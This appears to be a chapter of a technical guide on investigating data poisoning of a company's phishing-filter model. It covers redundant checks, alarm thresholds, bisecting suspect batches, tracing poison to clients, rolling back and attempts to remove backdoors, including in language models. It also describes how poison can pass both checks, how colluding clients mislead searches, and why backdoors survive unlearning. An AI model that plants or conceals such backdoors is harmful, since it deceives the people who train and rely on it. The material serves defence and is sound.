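One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when a second check also flags the batch. If the second check has the same error rates and errs independently, both will flag a clean batch 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time. That is about one false alarm a year, and half of the remaining alarms are real. But both checks will flag a poisoned batch only 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time, compared with 95% for one check.

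Multiplying the rates is wrong if the checks fail on the same batches. The general rule is

P(both flag a clean batch) = P(first flags it) × P(second flags it, given that the first did)

Suppose a hospital joins as a client, and neither the reference model nor the trusted messages cover hospital mail. The hospital's honest labels will often differ from the reference model's, and its batch will improve a test model less than other batches do. Both checks then flag the batch for the same reason. The table shows what happens if the second check repeats half of the first one's errors, both false alarms and misses.

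| Rule | Errors | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the poisoned batch | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | – | 31 | 95% | 3% |
| Both must flag | Independent | 1 | 90% | 49% |
| Both must flag | Half shared | 16 | 92.5% | 6% |
| Either may flag | Independent | 61 | 99.75% | 2% |
| Either may flag | Half shared | 47 | 97.5% | 2% |

If an attacker designs poison that passes both checks, the second check adds no protection against it. To measure how much the checks' errors overlap, the company can run both on the same past batches and drill poison and count the errors they share.

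### When to warn, quarantine or block

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm and H the harm from ignoring a real one. Acting is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a poisoned release costs the company $200,000, leaving out one clean batch costs $500, and holding back a release for a week costs $20,000 because the old filter misses new kinds of phishing. The company should then leave out a batch if p, the probability that it is poisoned, is above 0.25%, but hold back the release only if p is above 9%. If one check raises an alarm, p is 3%, so the company should quarantine the batch and train on the other 19. If two independent checks both raise an alarm, p is 49%, so the company should also hold back the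 release.

A warning is enough for signs that are common in normal weeks, such as a small change in the share of phishing. If a check almost never raises false alarms, as with a hash comparison, the pipeline can block the batch without review. Most statistical checks fall between these cases, and quarantine is the better response for them. Quarantine needs a deadline, so if nobody has examined a batch by Sunday at 02:00, the run should go ahead without it.

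Losing data to false alarms matters more when the alarms fall on the same few clients. Losing 31 of 1,040 batches is minor overall, but if all 31 come from two clients with unusual mail, each loses about 30% of its batches. The filter may then get worse at handling their mail.

An attacker may also trigger alarms deliberately. If any alarm stopped the release, one client could send an odd batch every week and keep an outdated filter in service. Quarantining only the odd batch prevents this, but five clients acting together could still leave the run with 15 batches, below its minimum of 16. A surge of false user reports could similarly trigger the withdrawal of a live model, so an analyst should confirm a sample of the reports first.

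### Following one alarm to its end

Suppose the check after training quarantines Sunday's model. On 700 held-out messages that imitate banks, accuracy has fallen from 96% to 90%, although overall accuracy has hardly changed.

**Freeze the release.** The current filter stays in service. The company suspends automatic retries and any job that deletes old batches.

After a failed check, investigators need the batches, the model, the gate results and the run's provenance record in storage that the pipeline cannot overwrite. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) proposes a procedure for investigating AI incidents. Its list of possible causes includes poisoning, drift, a substituted model, and a model that produced a harmful result while working as designed, without any attack.

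To rule out chance, the company trains three more models on the same data with new random seeds. If a sound training run shows such a drop one time in 20, all three will show it by chance only once in 8,000 tries. These runs are for diagnosis, so passing doesn't clear the model for release. They all use the same test messages, so the company should also label some new bank imitations in case the old ones are unrepresentative.

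To find the bad batch, the company leaves out ten of the 20 batches and retrains. If the fault disappears, the bad batch is among the ten left out; otherwise it is among the ten kept. Repeating this narrows the possible batches from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, which takes at most five retrainings, compared with 20 if the company tested each batch separately.

Training on less data can lower accuracy by itself, so the company needs to know how large that effect is in a normal week. Each round can also give the wrong answer. If a single training run gives the right answer 95% of the time, all five rounds are right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A majority vote of three runs per round raises this to 96%. This takes 15 runs in total, or at most 7.5 hours on one machine.

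Halving can fail when several clients act together. If two clients each sent enough poison to cause the fault, the fault remains when either one is left out. The company then wrongly clears the batches it left out, and the search can identify an honest client as the source. Training only on the suspected half avoids this mistake but fails when the poison works only in combination, as with the 14 messages split between two batches in the earlier example.

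Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, prove an extreme version of the problem. Let Θ_c be the set of models that fit the clean data best and Θ_p the set that fit the poisoned data best. If some models belong to both sets, then for any mixture with a clean share α between 0 and 1,

best models for the mixture = Θ_c ∩ Θ_p

The share of poison, α, doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so removing one of two poisoned batches changes α but not the set of best models. A backdoor can meet this condition, because a large enough model can learn one rule for inputs with the trigger and another for the rest. Real training rarely finds a perfect fit, so the amount of poison matters in practice.

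The company should then remove the suspect batch, retrain the model one last time and re-evaluate it to test whether the search was right. If the fault persists, the company has blamed the wrong client or missed an accomplice, and it can use the random-subset method described earlier. If the fault disappears, the new model still has to pass every gate.

The company should discard the whole batch, not just the messages that look poisoned. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which attackers manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining did not remove the harm even when the researchers had deleted 80% of the manipulated examples. For the phishing company, that would mean removing 160 of 200 poisoned messages and having the new model learn the same behaviour from the other 40.

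Evidence from a language model also favours removing whole sources. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traced a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2, an openly released model, to the pairs of better and worse answers used in its later training. Filtering out the identified pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, while removing all data from the problematic source models reduced it by 85%. Nobody had planted the behaviour, so tracing a fault to a source doesn't prove the source was malicious.

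### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

Some poison passes every gate, and the investigation starts only when a user reports a phishing message that got through. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, introduced a method for tracing such a message to the examples responsible:

1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Make the model approximately unlearn one group.
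3. If the model still gives the wrong answer, clear that group.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until no more groups can be cleared.

Analyzing training examples in groups suits poison whose individual examples have little effect. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poison. Influence functions stayed below 69% on both measures for a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues stress precision because a false positive can lead to a false accusation. Provenance records then connect the identified examples to a client or a break-in.

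Later work names contributors directly. Camel, a method that Rose and colleagues examine, unlearns each contributor's data in turn and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It does this approximately, by training the model to treat all labels as equally likely for that contributor's examples. Suppose a backdoor has raised the probability of "legitimate" to 1 for triggered messages, and several clients contributed equal amounts of poison. In Rose and colleagues' simplified model, unlearning one client's share s of the poison changes that probability to

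1 − s(1 − 1/C)

where C is the number of classes. With two classes, the result is 0.75 if two clients share the work and 0.95 if ten do. Exact retraining without one client could leave the probability at 1, so the approximate method copes better with accomplices, but its signal weakens as their number grows.

UTrace avoids unlearning altogether. It compares the gradient of the wrong answer, z′, with that of each training example, z, at several points saved during training:

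score(z) = Σₜ ηₜ cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(z′))

Here gₜ is the gradient at saved point t, ηₜ is the learning rate, and the cosine is high when two gradients point in similar directions. A client's score is the average score of its k highest-scoring examples. If 20 of a client's 1,000 messages score 0.9 and the others 0, averaging all of them gives 0.018, while averaging the top 20 gives 0.9. Rose and colleagues tested the method on ten attacks and report that it works at low poison rates and against poison spread over several owners. The company has to save the required data during training, before it knows of any attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends tracing to systems in which clients train on their own data.

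Developers of large language models seldom keep gradients. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents CodeTracer, which needs only the reported bad code, the prompt that produced it and the fine-tuning files. An external language model first describes the unsafe logic. A search program then retrieves the files most similar to the bad code, comparing one function at a time so that a long harmless file can't hide a short malicious one. Finally, the language model judges whether each retrieved file contains the same unsafe logic. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false positives, even though most of the attacks used only 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files.

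But CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the bad output, and resemblance doesn't show that a file caused it. It could flag an honest programmer's file that contains the same insecure function and miss poison that looks different from the output. Li and colleagues test for a related mistake in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* by including harmless examples that contain the trigger. A tracing method should not flag the people who supplied those examples.

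Rose and Gao and their colleagues assume that reports are honest. A dishonest user could flood the company with reports or submit one designed to incriminate another client. Contributors may also disguise their influence, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research on attribution has rarely considered this. The company should confirm any accusation by retraining without the accused client's data.

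### Which earlier model is safe?

While it investigates, the company may want to return to an earlier model, as AWS recommends. But even an earlier model that passed every check may be poisoned, because the checks may have missed an attack.

Suppose the company discovers client 7's poison in week 30. A search of the stored batches shows that the client began sending it in week 22, in amounts too small to raise an alarm. Week 29's model is therefore poisoned too, and the last model from before the attack is week 21's. To find it, the company needs a record of which batches went into which model. In a pipeline that keeps updating one model, every version after week 21 inherits the poison, including those from weeks when client 7 sent nothing.

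The company should also check its reference model in the same way. If it approved week 25's model as the new reference, the gates have since compared clients' labels and new models with a poisoned model. In that case, the company should restore the previous reference and repeat those checks.

Week 21's filter is only a stopgap because it will miss phishing methods that appeared later. A training run takes 30 minutes, so the company can soon replace the filter with a model trained on week 30's other 19 batches. This works only if the company has kept the data, and keeping it may conflict with a privacy law or a client's contract. If the company has deleted the recent batches, it may have to use the old filter until the next week's data arrives.

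### Can a company repair the model without retraining it?

Retraining a large model may cost too much. Cheaper options are fine-tuning it on clean data and machine unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. Each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training's computing time. None matched retraining across the attacks tested.

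The results depended heavily on the attack. When 1,250 poisoned examples had lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, continuing to train on the remaining data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. The same method typically failed against targeted attacks, but the model stayed accurate on ordinary pictures, so a team that checked only that accuracy would think the repair had worked. *MUBox* (2025), a separate evaluation, also found that success varied with the type and setting of the attack, even when the poisoned data was known.

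Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to undo, which they tested on simple linear models. Poison moves a model's parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in a direction almost perpendicular to the updates that clean examples produce, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

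They also propose a harmless way to test an unlearning method. The tester adds random noise to some training examples and keeps a copy of the noise. The trained model's gradients correlate with that noise, and the correlation should vanish if unlearning works. The phishing company could include this test in a drill before relying on unlearning in an emergency.

Unlearning may have an advantage over retraining when investigators have found only some of the poison. A retrained model learns the backdoor again from whatever poison remains, as Schoepf and Foster (2024) also point out in *Potion*. Selective Synaptic Dampening weakens parameters that matter much more to the identified poison than to other data, which can disable the backdoor even for examples nobody has found. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, this method removed a simple patch backdoor when given 10% of the poisoned examples.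 Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But the original version was among Pawelczyk and colleagues' eight methods, so success against a simple patch is weak evidence about other attacks.

Fine-tuning can give very different results even against the same kind of backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) used it on CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trigger. In one setup, it reduced attack success to 5% or less in all 11 runs. In another, it did so in only one of eight runs, and the attack success rate still averaged 37%. The setups differed in network, poison rate and other ways, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the failure.

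Xu and colleagues also applied eight repair methods to models whose training data contained almost no poison and which had no working backdoor. Seven of the methods reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. A loss of accuracy after a repair therefore doesn't show that the repair removed anything. A gain can also be misleading, because the standard settings for three of the 16 attacks in BackdoorBench never lower the learning rate during training. The resulting models are less accurate than they could be, so fine-tuning improves them whether or not they are poisoned. The phishing company could apply any repair to its reference model as well and compare the changes.

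*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for language models. The researchers studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Twenty steps of training on clean text (about 84 million tokens) left the backdoors intact. The researchers then repeated the training with one known trigger added to 1% of the texts, each time followed by the text's ordinary continuation. This taught the model to ignore that trigger, and sometimes others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French.

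A developer might therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it later, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor with it. This is unlikely to work on every kind of backdoor, since those that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. However, BAIT, the scanner described earlier, is best at finding that kind. The researchers also planted most of the backdoors themselves in the same format, with three unusual words as the trigger, so an attacker's backdoor may be less closely related to the one the developer removes.

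If the poison is in the phishing company's own fine-tuning data, the company doesn't have to rely on these methods. It can fine-tune the supplier's base model again without the bad client's examples. If the base model is poisoned, the company needs a replacement from the supplier. Until one arrives, it can try a repair and, if someone has found the trigger, measure the attack success rate before and after. If nobody has found the trigger, good scores on ordinary questions are little evidence that the repair worked.
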